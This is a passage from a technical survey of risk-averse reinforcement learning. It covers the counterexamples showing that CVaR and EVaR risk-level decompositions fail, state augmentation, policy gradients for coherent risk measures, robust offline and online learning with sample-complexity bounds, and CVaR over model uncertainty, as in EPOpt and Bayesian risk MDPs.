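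In their experiment, the agent had to cross a grid without hitting an obstacle. They computed policies on one map and tested them in 400 runs on maps where each obstacle had a 50% chance of being shifted by one cell. The risk-neutral policy failed more than 120 times. The policy for level 0.11 failed 5 times, and its successful routes cost only about 4% more. This is good evidence that the method can produce a cautious policy, but because the risk-neutral policy was the only comparison, it is no evidence that the policy has the highest possible CVaR.

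### The counterexample

Others used the recursion for problems including motion planning for automated vehicles. In 2023, *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, by Hau, Delage, Ghavamzadeh and Petrik, showed that the recursion can give the wrong answer no matter how finely one divides the risk levels.

Their counterexample has one decision. The agent starts in state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. In state 2 it receives a reward of 10. In state 1 it chooses between a certain reward of 0 and a gamble that gives −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. The risk level is 0.5.

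There are two deterministic policies. If the agent always bets in state 1, its return is −50 with probability 0.2, 10 with probability 0.5 and 100 with probability 0.3. The worst half consists of all the −50s and some of the 10s, so the CVaR is $(0.2 \times (-50) + 0.3 \times 10)/0.5 = -14$. If it always takes the sure 0, the worst half of its returns are all 0, so the CVaR is 0. Randomising does not help, since betting with probability $d$ has a CVaR of $-14d$, so the best achievable CVaR is 0.

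In the recursion, the adversary first chooses a probability $\zeta$ for state 1. The cap allows any value from 0 to 1, and the risk level in state 1 becomes $0.5 \times \zeta/0.5 = \zeta$. The table gives the resulting average for each policy. The recursion uses the last column because it picks the better action in state 1 separately for each risk level.

| $\zeta$ | Always bet | Always take 0 | Better of the two |
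|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.4 | −14 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Lowest over all $\zeta$ | −14 | 0 | 4 |

The recursion gives 4, which no policy can achieve. The adversary would choose $\zeta = 0.4$ against the bet and $\zeta = 1$ against the sure 0. A real agent has to settle on one policy and face the worst $\zeta$ for it, which is a maximum over policies of a minimum over $\zeta$. The recursion reverses this order, as if the agent could see $\zeta$ first and switch to the bet whenever $\zeta$ exceeds 0.6. The agent cannot do this, because $\zeta$ is only part of the worst-case calculation and nothing in state 1 reveals it.

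Moving second never hurts the agent, so any error in the recursion overstates the best CVaR, which is a drawback in a method meant to guard against bad outcomes.

The recursion can also choose a bad action. In a second example from Hau and colleagues, again at level 0.5 and with two equally likely starting states, state 2 gives a return of 200. State 1 has three actions: a sure 0, a moderate bet that returns −100 or 400 with equal probability, and a riskier bet. The moderate bet has the best CVaR of the whole return, $(0.25 \times (-100) + 0.25 \times 200)/0.5 = 50$. The recursion never selects it, because at every level one of the other two actions in state 1 is at least as good. It selects one of those and computes a value of 100, but the true value is 0. Hau and colleagues show that the loss from such mistakes has no upper limit and that they can occur at any level strictly between 0 and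 1.

### Fixed policies, EVaR and VaR

The CVaR decomposition is correct for a fixed policy because the calculation involves only the adversary's minimum, with no maximum over policies to misplace. That minimum can be taken in two stages. The adversary first chooses how much probability to give each state, then divides it among the outcomes that follow. CVaR caps the probability of each outcome separately, so once the state probabilities are set, the adversary's options in one state do not depend on what it does in another. Each state therefore becomes a separate CVaR problem at the adjusted level.

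Ni and Lai proposed the same recursion for EVaR in 2022, with the same rule for updating the level. Hau and colleagues show that this version fails even for a fixed policy. EVaR limits the average logarithm of the probability ratios, so the adversary may exceed a ratio of $1/\alpha$ for some outcomes if the ratios for others are lower. The rule for CVaR forbids any ratio above $1/\alpha$. In their example, a single random draw pays 1 or 0 with equal probability, the level is 0.75 and the agent has nothing to decide. The KL limit lets the adversary raise the probability of 0 to about 0.86, which gives an EVaR of 0.14. The published recursion limits that probability to $0.5/0.75 = 2/3$ and gives 0.33, which is the CVaR.

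Hau and colleagues correct the evaluation by letting the adversary choose a separate risk level for each state, subject to one limit on the average. Their formula works for fixed policies but, like the CVaR recursion, it fails once the agent also chooses actions.

VaR escapes the problem because its definition involves no adversary. One can treat $\alpha$ as an allowance of failures, meaning returns below the threshold, and divide it among the next states, giving state $s$ a conditional failure probability of $\zeta_s$:

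$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(X) = \sup_{\zeta}\Big\{\min_s \mathrm{VaR}_{\zeta_s}(X \mid s) \;:\; \sum_s p_s\,\zeta_s \le \alpha\Big\}.$$

Dividing the allowance is now a maximisation, like choosing the policy, and two maximisations can be done in either order. The minimum over states causes no problem either, because the agent can see which state it is in and chooses a separate action for each one.

In the first counterexample at level 0.3, the agent can secure a VaR of 10 by betting in state 1. The bet falls short of 10 with probability 0.4, which uses $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$ of the 0.3 allowance, and the return in state 2 never falls short. Hau and colleagues extend the recursion to longer runs and prove that it finds the best policy. So of these three measures, only VaR can be optimised correctly by a recursion on risk levels, and it is also the only one that is not convex and ignores how bad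 the failures are.

### Why one policy cannot serve every risk level

Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, look for the cause of the failure in how policies that depend on the risk level are evaluated. They prove that the recursion's value for such a policy is never below the policy's true CVaR, and they determine exactly when the two are equal.

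The recursion is accurate if and only if, for some true worst case for the policy, every point of every run can be assigned a risk level that meets three conditions. First, the level starts at $\alpha$ and ends at $\alpha$ times the factor by which the worst case reweights that run. Second, at each step, the levels of the possible next states, averaged with their nominal probabilities, equal the current level. Third, at each assigned level, the policy prescribes the action that the agent took.

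In the second counterexample, the recursion's policy takes the riskier bet in state 1 at levels above 0.5 and the certain return of 0 otherwise. The recursion leaves the level at 0.5 in both states, so the agent takes the certain 0, and its overall return is 0 or 200. The true worst case doubles the probability of state 1, which corresponds to a level of 1 there. But at level 1 the policy takes the riskier bet, so the recursion evaluates this worst case using an action that the agent does not take.

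This contradiction cannot arise for policies that ignore the risk level, which also explains why the original decomposition works for them. Some policies that use the level also avoid the contradiction. For the same problem, Godbout and Durand construct one that takes the moderate bet at levels of 0.5 and above. The recursion correctly computes its value as 50, and the policy is optimal for a starting level of 0.5. The risk level can therefore be enough information for an optimal policy, even though the recursion does not find that policy.

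Godbout and Durand also show that a single policy that depends only on the state and the current level cannot always be optimal for every starting level. In the same problem, the best action in state 1 is the sure 0 for a starting level of 0.25, the moderate bet for 0.5 and the riskier bet for 0.75. Under all three policies, the agent reaches state 1 at a current level of 0.5, so a single policy would have to take all three actions there. A better algorithm cannot remove this conflict, so they recommend computing a policy for one chosen starting level. They leave open whether every policy has an equivalent that uses the risk level and whose value the recursion computes correctly.

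### Adding accumulated reward to the state

A sound method starts from the other formula for CVaR, the search over one number. With $z$ for that number, which acts as a target for the return,

$$\max_\pi \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \max_z \Big\{ z - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\min_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[\max(z - X,\, 0)\big]\Big\}.$$

Both outer operations are maximisations, so their order doesn't matter. For a fixed target $z$, the agent minimises an ordinary expectation, the average shortfall below $z$. The shortfall depends on the total return, so the agent must track the reward collected so far or, equivalently, how much of the target remains. Bäuerle and Ott developed this approach for CVaR in 2011.

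Let $W_k(s,z)$ be the smallest expected shortfall from state $s$ with $k$ steps left and a remaining target of $z$. Without discounting,

$$W_k(s,z) = \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,W_{k-1}\big(s',\, z - r(s,a,s')\big), \qquad W_0(s,z) = \max(z,0).$$

Each reward lowers the remaining target, and whatever remains at the end is the shortfall. In the first counterexample, with a target of 10, the expected shortfall in state 1 is 24 if the agent bets and 10 if it takes a certain reward of 0, so it doesn't bet. State 2 has no shortfall. The average shortfall is therefore 5, which gives a value of $10 - 5/0.5 = 0$. No other target gives more than 0, so the method finds the correct value.

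The target also keeps the agent to its plan. In Gagne and Dayan's example, the best target is 1. When the agent reaches B, the bet has an expected shortfall of $0.1 \times 3 = 0.3$ and the sure 0 has a shortfall of 1, so the agent bets, as planned.

The drawback is the size of the enlarged state. Risk levels lie between 0 and 1 in every problem, but accumulated reward has no natural bound or scale, so the designer needs a new grid for each application. The grid is small in easy cases, such as twenty plays of the gamble, which have only 21 possible totals because the total depends only on the number of losses. If each of the twenty steps instead had its own pair of possible rewards, there could be $2^{20}$ totals, about a million.

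The recursion for $W$ does not contain $\alpha$, so a complete table over targets serves every risk level, and only the final search over $z$ has to be repeated. Godbout and Durand's further objection, that the method finds the policy for one risk level at a time, applies to a program that computes a policy for a single target.

Optimising EVaR does not require tracking accumulated reward. EVaR is also defined by a maximisation, here over $\beta$, which can be swapped with the maximisation over policies. For each $\beta$, the agent solves an entropic problem step by step, using the shrinking parameter if there is discounting. It then keeps the policy with the highest value of $\mathrm{ERM}_\beta(X) + (\log\alpha)/\beta$ across all the $\beta$ values searched. This replaces one large table with a smaller problem for each $\beta$.

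## Learning a cautious policy from samples

The calculations so far assumed that the nominal probabilities were known. A learning agent has only samples, which come from running its own policy, from a simulator, or from old records. These are enough to estimate an average, but risk measures are harder to estimate because they depend on outcomes that rarely appear in the data, or on worst-case dynamics that generated none of it.

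### Why averages are easier

Temporal-difference learning can work from single transitions because one sampled next state gives an unbiased estimate of the average next value, but risk measures lack this property. The earlier gamble loses 50 one time in ten and otherwise pays 10. An agent that computes CVaR at level 0.15 from a single result gets that result back, so its estimates average 4, the ordinary mean, when the true CVaR is −30. With ten results per estimate the average is −21.3, and with a hundred it is −29.7. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Coherent Risk Measures and Non-linear Function Approximation* (Lam, Verma and colleagues, 2023) therefore assumes a simulator that can draw many next states from the same state and action.

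Tail estimates are also noisy, because only about a fraction $\alpha$ of the runs fall in the tail. With $N$ plays of the gamble, the standard error is $18/\sqrt{N}$ for the mean and about $120/\sqrt{N}$ for the CVaR, so estimating the CVaR to the same accuracy takes about 44 times as many plays. For returns within a fixed range, the number of runs needed grows at worst in proportion to $1/\alpha$.

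Nested risk adds a further problem, because the data come from the nominal dynamics and not the adversary's. The agent could correct for this by weighting each run by its probability under the adversary's dynamics divided by its probability under the nominal dynamics. Over twenty plays of the gamble at level 0.15, these weights average one, but their mean square is about $1.6 \times 10^{13}$. Dividing the number of runs by this figure gives roughly the equivalent number of worst-case runs, which is less than one even for a trillion runs. Under static CVaR, no run has a weight above 6.7, so reweighting is practical.

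### Policy gradients for CVaR

Policy gradient methods rely on the gradient of a policy's value with respect to its parameters $\theta$. For a run with return $X$, the gradient of the mean is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[X] = \mathbb{E}[X g], \qquad g = \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

The vector $g$, the score of the run, is the direction in which to change $\theta$ to make the run's actions more likely. The dynamics do not depend on $\theta$, so they drop out of the formula and the agent does not need a model of them.

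Tamar, Chow and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Gradient for Coherent Risk Measures*, extended this to static coherent measures. Their formula for CVaR, rewritten for returns and with $q$ for the VaR at level $\alpha$, is

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}\big[(X - q)\, g\, \mathbf{1}\{X < q\}\big].$$

Only runs that fall below $q$ contribute. Each of them makes its own actions less likely, in proportion to its shortfall.

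This explains an oddity in an earlier table, where an agent that accepted the gamble with probability 0.97 learned to always accept it. At that probability, $q$ is 10. Accepting falls short of 10 by an average of 6, while declining always falls short by 10, so the gradient update makes accepting more likely. If the agent accepts half the time, $q$ is 0. Declining then has no shortfall and accepting has an average shortfall of 5, so the agent learns to decline.

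### The general formula

For any other coherent measure, let $\xi$ be the weight that the adversary gives a run, meaning the ratio of its worst-case probability to its nominal one. Tamar and colleagues assume that the risk envelope has an explicit form: the weights are nonnegative, average one and satisfy smooth convex constraints $f_i(\xi, p_\theta) \le 0$. (Equality constraints work the same way.) Let $\lambda$ be the Lagrange multiplier for the condition that the weights average one, and $\mu_i$ the multipliers for the other constraints. Then

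$$\nabla_\theta\, \rho(X) = \mathbb{E}\big[\xi^*(X - \lambda)\, g\big] + \sum_i \mu_i\, \nabla_\theta f_i(\xi^*, p_\theta),$$

where $\xi^*$ is the adversary's best choice. The proof uses the envelope theorem. A small change in $\theta$ also changes the adversary's best weights, but this has no first-order effect on the optimal value, so one can hold the weights fixed while differentiating.

The expectation is an ordinary policy gradient over reweighted runs. The sum over constraints accounts for any change in the envelope when the policy changes. For CVaR, the caps on the weights are constants, so this sum is zero, $\lambda$ equals $q$, and the weights are $1/\alpha$ below $q$ and zero above it. For EVaR, the limit on KL divergence depends on the policy, and the expectation and the sum combine into $-\frac{1}{\beta}\mathbb{E}[\xi^* g]$, with $\xi^*$ proportional to $e^{-\beta X}$. Every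 run then contributes, and worse runs get exponentially larger weights.

The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy $N$ times and record the return and the score of each run.
2. Give each run a nominal probability of $1/N$ and find the weights in the envelope that minimise the weighted average return. This is a convex problem with one variable per run. For CVaR, sorting the runs solves it.
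3. Put the weights and multipliers into the gradient formula, using averages over the $N$ runs.
4. Move $\theta$ a small step along the estimated gradient.

Tamar and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the estimated gradient converges to the true gradient as $N$ grows. They aim only for a local optimum, which can be poor, as it is for the agent that ends up always accepting the gamble.

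Their test is a choice between three assets. Two have normally distributed returns, and the third has a Pareto distribution with a mean of 3, a minimum of 1 and infinite variance. They trained one policy to maximise the mean return, one to maximise the mean minus the standard deviation, and one to maximise the mean minus the semideviation, which is the root-mean-square shortfall below the mean. Each step used 10,000 samples. The table gives the exact value of each asset under each objective.

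| Asset | Mean | Mean minus semideviation | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean 1, standard deviation 1 | 1 | 0.29 | 0 |
| Normal, mean 4, standard deviation 6 | 4 | −0.24 | −2 |
| Pareto, mean 3 | 3 | 1.64 | $-\infty$ |

The policy trained on the semideviation, which gives a coherent measure, learned to choose the Pareto asset. The policy trained on the standard deviation chose the first asset, which is a foolish choice because the Pareto asset never pays less than 1 and is more likely than the first asset to pay more than any given amount above 1. The problem has only one step and three actions, so it is hardly a test of learning.

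### When training ignores success

The CVaR gradient discards every run above $q$, including the successes from which the agent most needs to learn. Suppose one action opens a door and earns 10, another earns nothing, and the agent picks the first with probability $d$. If the agent fails more than 15% of the time, the worst 15% of its runs all earn 0. The CVaR at level 0.15 is therefore 0 for all such $d$, and its gradient is also 0. Even an agent that succeeds in 80% of its runs gets no learning signal from those successes. More samples do not help, because the exact gradient is zero too.

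Greenberg and co-authors described this failure in 2022 and called it "blindness to success". Their main remedy is to start training at level 1, where CVaR is the ordinary mean, and gradually lower the level to its target. The level cannot fall much faster than the agent improves. In the door example, the signal at level 0.3 vanishes unless the agent already succeeds more than 70% of the time. Their method also makes difficult conditions more common in training than in reality and corrects for this with weights. This yields more tail runs for the same effort, but it cannot remove a plateau in the objective itself.

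Changing the objective can remove the plateau. With 90% of the weight on the mean and 10% on CVaR, the gradient with respect to $d$ is 9 in that region, compared with 10 for the mean alone. With entropic risk at $\beta = 0.05$, the gradient starts at 7.9. EVaR does not help, because at level 0.15 its adversary can also make failure certain whenever the probability of failure is at least 0.15.

Zhang and colleagues instead treat the agent's random choice of action as risk-neutral. The right action is then worth 10 and the wrong one 0, so the plateau disappears. But this works only if the failures come from the policy. If even the right action failed half the time, its CVaR would also be 0.

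### Actor-critic learning for nested risk

Tamar and colleagues also derive a gradient for nested coherent risk. Estimating it requires runs under the adversary's dynamics. The agent computes the adversary's weights from estimated values, then uses a simulator to generate a run with reweighted transitions, drawing several next states at each state.

Coache and Jaimungal extend the approach to convex measures and to policies that change over a finite run. Their critic, the network that estimates values, learns by nested simulation. The program runs the current policy to collect states, then simulates many single steps from each state. For each step, it adds the immediate reward to the critic's estimate for the next state. It then applies the risk measure to all the sums from a given state to get the target for that state. The critic fits these targets by least squares.

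The actor, the network that chooses actions, uses the same simulated steps. For each batch, the program finds the adversary's weights and computes a one-step gradient like the one for static risk, with an extra term for the penalty. The exact gradient of the starting value would also include the policy's effect on later states along worst-case runs. The program leaves this out and averages the one-step gradients over states from nominal runs, so it doesn't have to sample worst-case runs.

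This simulation takes a lot of computation. For a problem with only five periods, Coache and Jaimungal used 300 episodes per update and 1,000 simulated steps from each state, a total of 1.5 million steps per update. Training took up to 24 hours, although the networks had just 16 units per layer.

They tested the method on three problems, with the same algorithm trained on the mean as the baseline:

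- In a trading problem, the agent buys and sells an asset whose price tends to return to its average. Under nested CVaR at level 0.2, it waited for larger price deviations before trading. Over 30,000 test episodes, its final wealth varied less and large losses were rarer.
- In a hedging problem, the agent sells a call option and trades the underlying share ten times in a month, paying 0.005 per share traded. It does not observe the share's volatility. More cautious settings again narrowed the spread of final wealth.
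- In a navigation problem, a rover crosses unpredictable terrain near a cliff, where a fall costs 100. More cautious rovers kept further from the edge.

A risk measure that combines CVaR with a KL penalty needed a larger penalty constant for the rover than for the financial problems, because the rover's costs were larger and the measure is not positively homogeneous.

The tests compare the spread of total returns with that of a risk-neutral agent, so they show that the setting for caution works in the intended direction, but not how close the policies come to the best nested value. Coache and Jaimungal prove that some network can approximate the value of a fixed policy as closely as desired. They leave open whether training finds that network and whether the actor and critic together converge to an optimal policy.

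### Robust fitted-Z iteration

Nested simulation is no use on the farm, which has no reliable simulator. Zhang and colleagues propose a method for learning from records, robust fitted-Z iteration, which relies on a special property of entropic risk. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. The earlier Bellman equation for nested entropic risk becomes

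$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) - \frac{\gamma}{\beta} \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\beta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')}\big].$$

There is no adversary left to solve for, but the logarithm sits outside the expectation. With one recorded next state, the logarithm and the exponential cancel, and the agent learns the ordinary mean again. The solution is to learn the expectation itself,

$$Z(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\beta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')}\big],$$

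and to take the logarithm afterwards. Since $Z$ is an average, a single next state gives an unbiased sample of it.

The method starts with $Z = 1$ everywhere. For each recorded transition from $s$ to $s'$ under $a$, it computes the target

$$y = \exp\Big(-\beta \max_{a'}\Big[r(s',a') - \frac{\gamma}{\beta}\log Z(s',a')\Big]\Big).$$

It then fits a new function $Z$ to these targets by least squares and repeats. Finally, the agent picks the action with the highest $r - \frac{\gamma}{\beta}\log Z$.

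If accepting the gamble leads to states worth 10 or −50 and $\beta$ is 0.05, the targets are 0.607 after a win and 12.18 after a loss. Their probability-weighted average is 1.764, which corresponds to a value of −11.4, as before. One loss affects the average as much as about 20 wins. At $\beta = 0.2$, one loss has the effect of about 160,000 wins. Targets on such different scales will be hard to fit with a network trained by least squares.

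Zhang and colleagues tested the method with a small neural network on a ring of 100 states, using the optimal risk-neutral policy as the baseline. The gap to the best entropic value fell close to zero. The learned policies had better worst-case returns over KL balls around the nominal dynamics than the risk-neutral policy, and the advantage grew with $\beta$. However, training became less stable as $\beta$ increased and needed careful tuning. A typical run took about five hours on a modern GPU, which is long for a problem with 100 states.

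### Exploring under an uncertainty set

Records help only if they cover the right situations. Zhang and colleagues assume that every state and action that any policy could reach, even under perturbed dynamics, appears in the data at least $1/C$ times as often as that policy would reach it. In ordinary learning from records, pessimism can weaken such assumptions by marking down actions with little data, so that the records need to cover only one good policy. Whether the same holds for their robust problem is an open question.

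An agent that collects its own data can instead add a bonus to the estimated values of actions it has rarely tried. In a robust problem, this makes it optimistic about what it has yet to learn in training, though it remains pessimistic about how deployment will differ from training. The bonus shrinks as data arrive, but the uncertainty set stays the same size.

Lam and colleagues apply optimism to nested coherent risk. For every state and action visited so far, their algorithm draws $m$ next states from a simulator and uses them to estimate the risk-adjusted value. It fits a smooth function to these estimates, adds the bonus, and follows the policy with the highest resulting value for an episode. They measure performance by regret, the total gap over $T$ episodes between the best achievable risk-adjusted value and the values of the policies used. If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the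 average gap per episode shrinks to zero.

Lam and colleagues' regret bound is the sum of a learning term, which grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, and a sampling term, which is $2TH$ times the error of a risk estimate based on $m$ draws, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode. That error normally falls as $1/\sqrt{m}$, so $m$ must grow in proportion to $T$ to keep the sampling term near $\sqrt{T}$. They state that for CVaR about $TH$ draws in total are enough, up to a logarithmic factor. This is hard to reconcile with their theorem, because $m$ would then barely grow with $T$.

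In one of their tests, a robot crosses a slippery room for a reward of 10 and loses points near obstacles. They trained it with nested CVaR at levels 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, using 100 draws per estimate. Over 50 test episodes, the total reward never fell below 3.0 at level 0.1, while the lowest totals at the other two levels were close to zero. The average reward was higher at level 0.9. A test on hourly euro–dollar exchange rates from 2017 gave a similar result. Both tests compared only different levels of the same algorithm.

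Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings*, dispense with the simulator. Their agent interacts with a single training environment and seeks the best worst-case return over an sa-rectangular set around it. Each episode has three stages:

1. Estimate the transition probabilities from all past episodes.
2. Work backwards from the last step with the robust Bellman equation, using an uncertainty set around the estimate. Add a bonus to each value and cap the result at $H$, the highest possible return.
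3. Follow the action with the highest value in each state for one episode, and add the new transitions to the data.

The agent needs no samples from the worst-case dynamics because it computes those dynamics from its estimated model. For a KL ball of radius $\sigma$, the calculation in each state is the same as for EVaR with $\sigma = -\log\alpha$ and requires a search over one number. The bonus shrinks with the square root of the number of visits. It is larger where the rarest observed transition has a low estimated probability, because the adversary can raise the probability of such a transition by a large factor.

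Ghosh and colleagues compared the algorithm with UCB-VI, a standard optimistic method, and with ORBIT, an earlier robust one. They used a betting game on biased coin flips and Frozen Lake, a grid world where the agent slips on ice and must avoid holes. Averaged over ten runs, the new algorithm had lower robust regret than UCB-VI and needed fewer episodes than its competitors to reach a given accuracy. The advantage grew with episode length. The lower regret relative to UCB-VI is expected, because UCB-VI does not optimise for robustness.

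Robust regret does not measure harm during training. An optimistic agent deliberately tries actions with unknown consequences, and the uncertainty set protects it only against differences between training and deployment. On the farm, the agent could lose a crop by trying an untested dose.

### How much data caution requires

The table compares bounds on the number of samples needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best value. $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, $\lvert\mathcal{F}\rvert$ is the number of candidate functions, and $P_{\min}$ is the smallest positive transition probability. The online rows ignore logarithmic factors and follow from regret bounds that Ghosh and colleagues prove or cite. The $\chi^2$ divergence between $q$ and $p$ is $\sum_i (q_i-p_i)^2/p_i$, and the total variation measure is $\sum_i |q_i-p_i|$.

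| Setting | Ordinary learning | Extra factor for the cautious version |
|---|---|---|
| Records, entropic risk | $C \log\lvert\mathcal{F}\rvert \,/\, \big((1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2\big)$ | $C\,\big(e^{\beta/(1-\gamma)}/\beta\big)^2$ |
| Online, $\chi^2$ set of radius $\sigma$ | $H^4SA/\varepsilon^2$ | $H(1+\sigma)$ |
| Online, KL set of radius $\sigma$ | $H^4SA/\varepsilon^2$ | $H e^{2H^2} / (P_{\min}\,\sigma^2)$ |
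| Online, total variation set of radius $\sigma$, lowest value known to be zero | $H^4SA/\varepsilon^2$ | $\min\{1,\, 1/(\sigma H)\}$ |

The last row shows that robustness can even reduce the number of samples needed for learning. If the lowest possible value is zero, as it is when there is a state from which the agent can earn no more reward, the agent already knows that the adversary's best move is to shift as much probability as the set allows to such a state. The larger the set, the less the rest of the dynamics matter, so the agent has less to learn.

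For $\chi^2$ sets, robustness requires moderately more data. Ghosh and colleagues prove a lower bound on regret that matches their upper bound up to logarithms, so by their analysis no algorithm can do much better. The factor $1+\sigma$ also appears in earlier results for agents with a full simulator, so learning online seems to require little extra data, after allowing for dynamics that differ from step to step. The extra factor of $H$ is unlikely to come from robustness, at least for small sets. As $\sigma$ goes to zero, their lower bound approaches $\sqrt{H^4SAK}$ for $K$ episodes, which is more than the $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$ that they quote for UCB-VI in the ordinary problem.

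The entropic factor in the first row is smallest when $\beta = 1-\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, and leaving aside the extra $C$, it is about 740 at $\beta = 0.1$ and about $5 \times 10^8$ at $\beta = 1$. It also rises as $\beta$ goes to zero. The problem becomes ordinary learning in that limit, so this growth must come from the method or its analysis. Zhang and colleagues do not know whether the exponential growth in $\beta/(1-\gamma)$ is unavoidable, though they point to results for similar problems that suggest it is. Panaganti and co-authors' earlier offline method, which puts a hard limit on the dynamics, has no exponential in its sample bound. However, the bound scales as the inverse square of the set's radius, and the method has to learn a second function for the adversary's problem.

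The theory for KL sets is far from settled. The bound contains the factor $e^{2H^2}$, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, and with ten steps this factor is about $7 \times 10^{86}$. The algorithm still learned in Frozen Lake, where episodes had 40 or 80 steps, so the bound must greatly overstate the difficulty of such problems. For learning from recorded data, Ghosh and colleagues cite a bound with the much smaller factor $e^H$. Their own lower bound for online learning has no exponential factor, so their algorithm is "near-optimal" in the KL case only if one ignores the dependence on episode length.

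It is also unclear whether rare transitions must greatly slow learning for an agent that guards against a KL ball, or whether current algorithms just handle them inefficiently. Ghosh and colleagues give two versions of their KL lower bound on regret, one with $P_{\min}$ in the denominator and one with $1-P_{\min}$. If $P_{\min}$ is 0.001, the first version raises the bound by a factor of about 32, while the second, which their proof sketch supports, barely raises it.

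## Risk over which model is correct

An agent that is unsure of the dynamics can treat the model itself as the random quantity and apply a risk measure to it. An uncertainty set only lists the plausible models, whereas here the agent has a distribution $\mu$ that also gives each one a weight. The weights may come from a Bayesian posterior (the probabilities of the models, updated on the data), from an ensemble of models fitted to the same records, or from a simulator whose settings the designer varies at random. Each policy $\pi$ has an expected return under each model $P$, and the agent maximises

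$$\rho_{P\sim\mu}\big(\mathbb{E}^{\pi,P}[\text{return}]\big).$$

The expectation averages over chance within a model, and $\rho$ handles the variation between models.

### Three models of one gamble

Suppose the agent does not know how often the gamble loses 50 instead of paying 10. It gives weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 to three models with loss probabilities of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. The gamble's mean payoff under these models is 7, 4 and −2, respectively. The weighted average loss probability is 0.1, the same as in the earlier nominal model.

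| Level | Worst-case weights on the models | Resulting loss probability | CVaR over models | CVaR over outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.1 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.14 | 1.6 | −2 |
| 0.3 | 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 0.167 | 0 | −10 |
| 0.15 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.2 | −2 | −30 |

As the level $\alpha$ falls, CVaR over models moves from the value under the average model to the value under the worst one, which it reaches at $\alpha = 0.2$. In the dual representation, an adversary can still multiply probabilities by at most $1/\alpha$, but it now reweights models. It cannot change the probabilities within a model, so the loss probability never exceeds 0.2. An adversary that reweights outcomes can raise it to 2/3 at $\alpha = 0.15$.

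### Two kinds of risk, two decisions

The two kinds of risk can favour different actions. Suppose a farmer chooses between two treatments. The first depends on the weather, and the farmer knows from long records that it earns 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 50 with probability 0.1. The second earns 8 every season if the pests are susceptible and loses 5 every season if they are resistant. The farmer thinks the probability of resistance is 0.2.

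At level 0.15, CVaR over models is 4 for the first treatment, because its mean is known, and −5 for the second, so the farmer chooses the first. A farmer who uses CVaR over outcomes chooses the second treatment instead, because that measure is −30 for the first and −5 for the second.

One season of the second treatment shows whether the pests are resistant and removes the model risk, but the −30 for the first treatment stays the same however many seasons pass. Partial evidence also reduces model risk in the three-model gamble. After 100 recorded plays with 10 losses, Bayes' rule changes the weights to about 0.11, 0.88 and 0.01. CVaR over models at level 0.15 rises from −2 to 3.6, so the agent now accepts, while CVaR over outcomes is still about −28.

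### EPOpt and randomised simulators

*EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) applied CVaR over models to neural-network policies for simulated robots. Each iteration of the algorithm draws 240 sets of physical parameters, runs the policy once with each set, and updates the policy using only the worst fraction of the runs. Training starts at CVaR level 1 and then moves to the target level, as in the later method of Greenberg and co-authors.

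A one-legged hopping robot was rewarded for moving forward without falling. In training, its torso mass followed a normal distribution with mean 6 and standard deviation 1.5, cut off at 3 and 9. Ground friction, joint damping and inertia also varied. A policy trained at a single mass fell over when the mass differed even slightly from that value.

| Training | Mean | 5th percentile | 10th percentile |
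|---|---|---|---|
| Single most likely model | 1,710 | 352 | 414 |
| Varied models, level 1 | 3,224 | 1,198 | 1,354 |
| Varied models, level 0.1 | 3,063 | 1,618 | 2,848 |
| Varied models, level 0.05 | 2,889 | 1,662 | 2,633 |

The whole gain in the mean comes from varying the models. Adding CVaR at level 0.1 doubles the 10th percentile but lowers the mean by 5%. Halving the level to 0.05 brings almost no further gain.

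EPOpt's objective ranks models by expected return, but its algorithm ranks single runs, so a run can rank low because of bad luck or a bad model. With one play per sampled model, the algorithm would value the three-model gamble at −30 instead of −2. This difference probably matters little for the hopper, because the robust policy's returns varied little within any one model.

### How caution fades as data arrive

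In Bayesian formulations, the distribution over models is a posterior inferred from data. *Bayesian Risk Markov Decision Processes* (Lin, Ren and Zhou, 2021) applies a risk measure to this posterior at every step and lets the agent anticipate the data it will collect later in the run. The paper presents this as a less conservative alternative to guarding against the worst model in a set.

Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, hold the posterior fixed while computing a policy and update it between episodes. Their Bellman equation is

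$$V(s) = \max_a\, \rho_{P\sim\mu}\Big(r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,V(s')\Big).$$

For CVaR, they prove how quickly the caution fades. Take a fixed policy and a state $s$ with $n_s$ recorded transitions under the policy's action, and let $\sigma_s$ be the standard deviation of the next state's value. With plenty of data, the average deduction in that state is approximately

$$\gamma\, k_\alpha\, \frac{\sigma_s}{\sqrt{n_s}}, \qquad k_\alpha = \frac{\varphi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)\big)}{\alpha},$$

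where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and distribution function of the standard normal. The deductions accumulate along the run with discounting, as rewards do. The factor $k_\alpha$ is 0 at level 1, about 1.55 at level 0.15 and about 2.67 at level 0.01.

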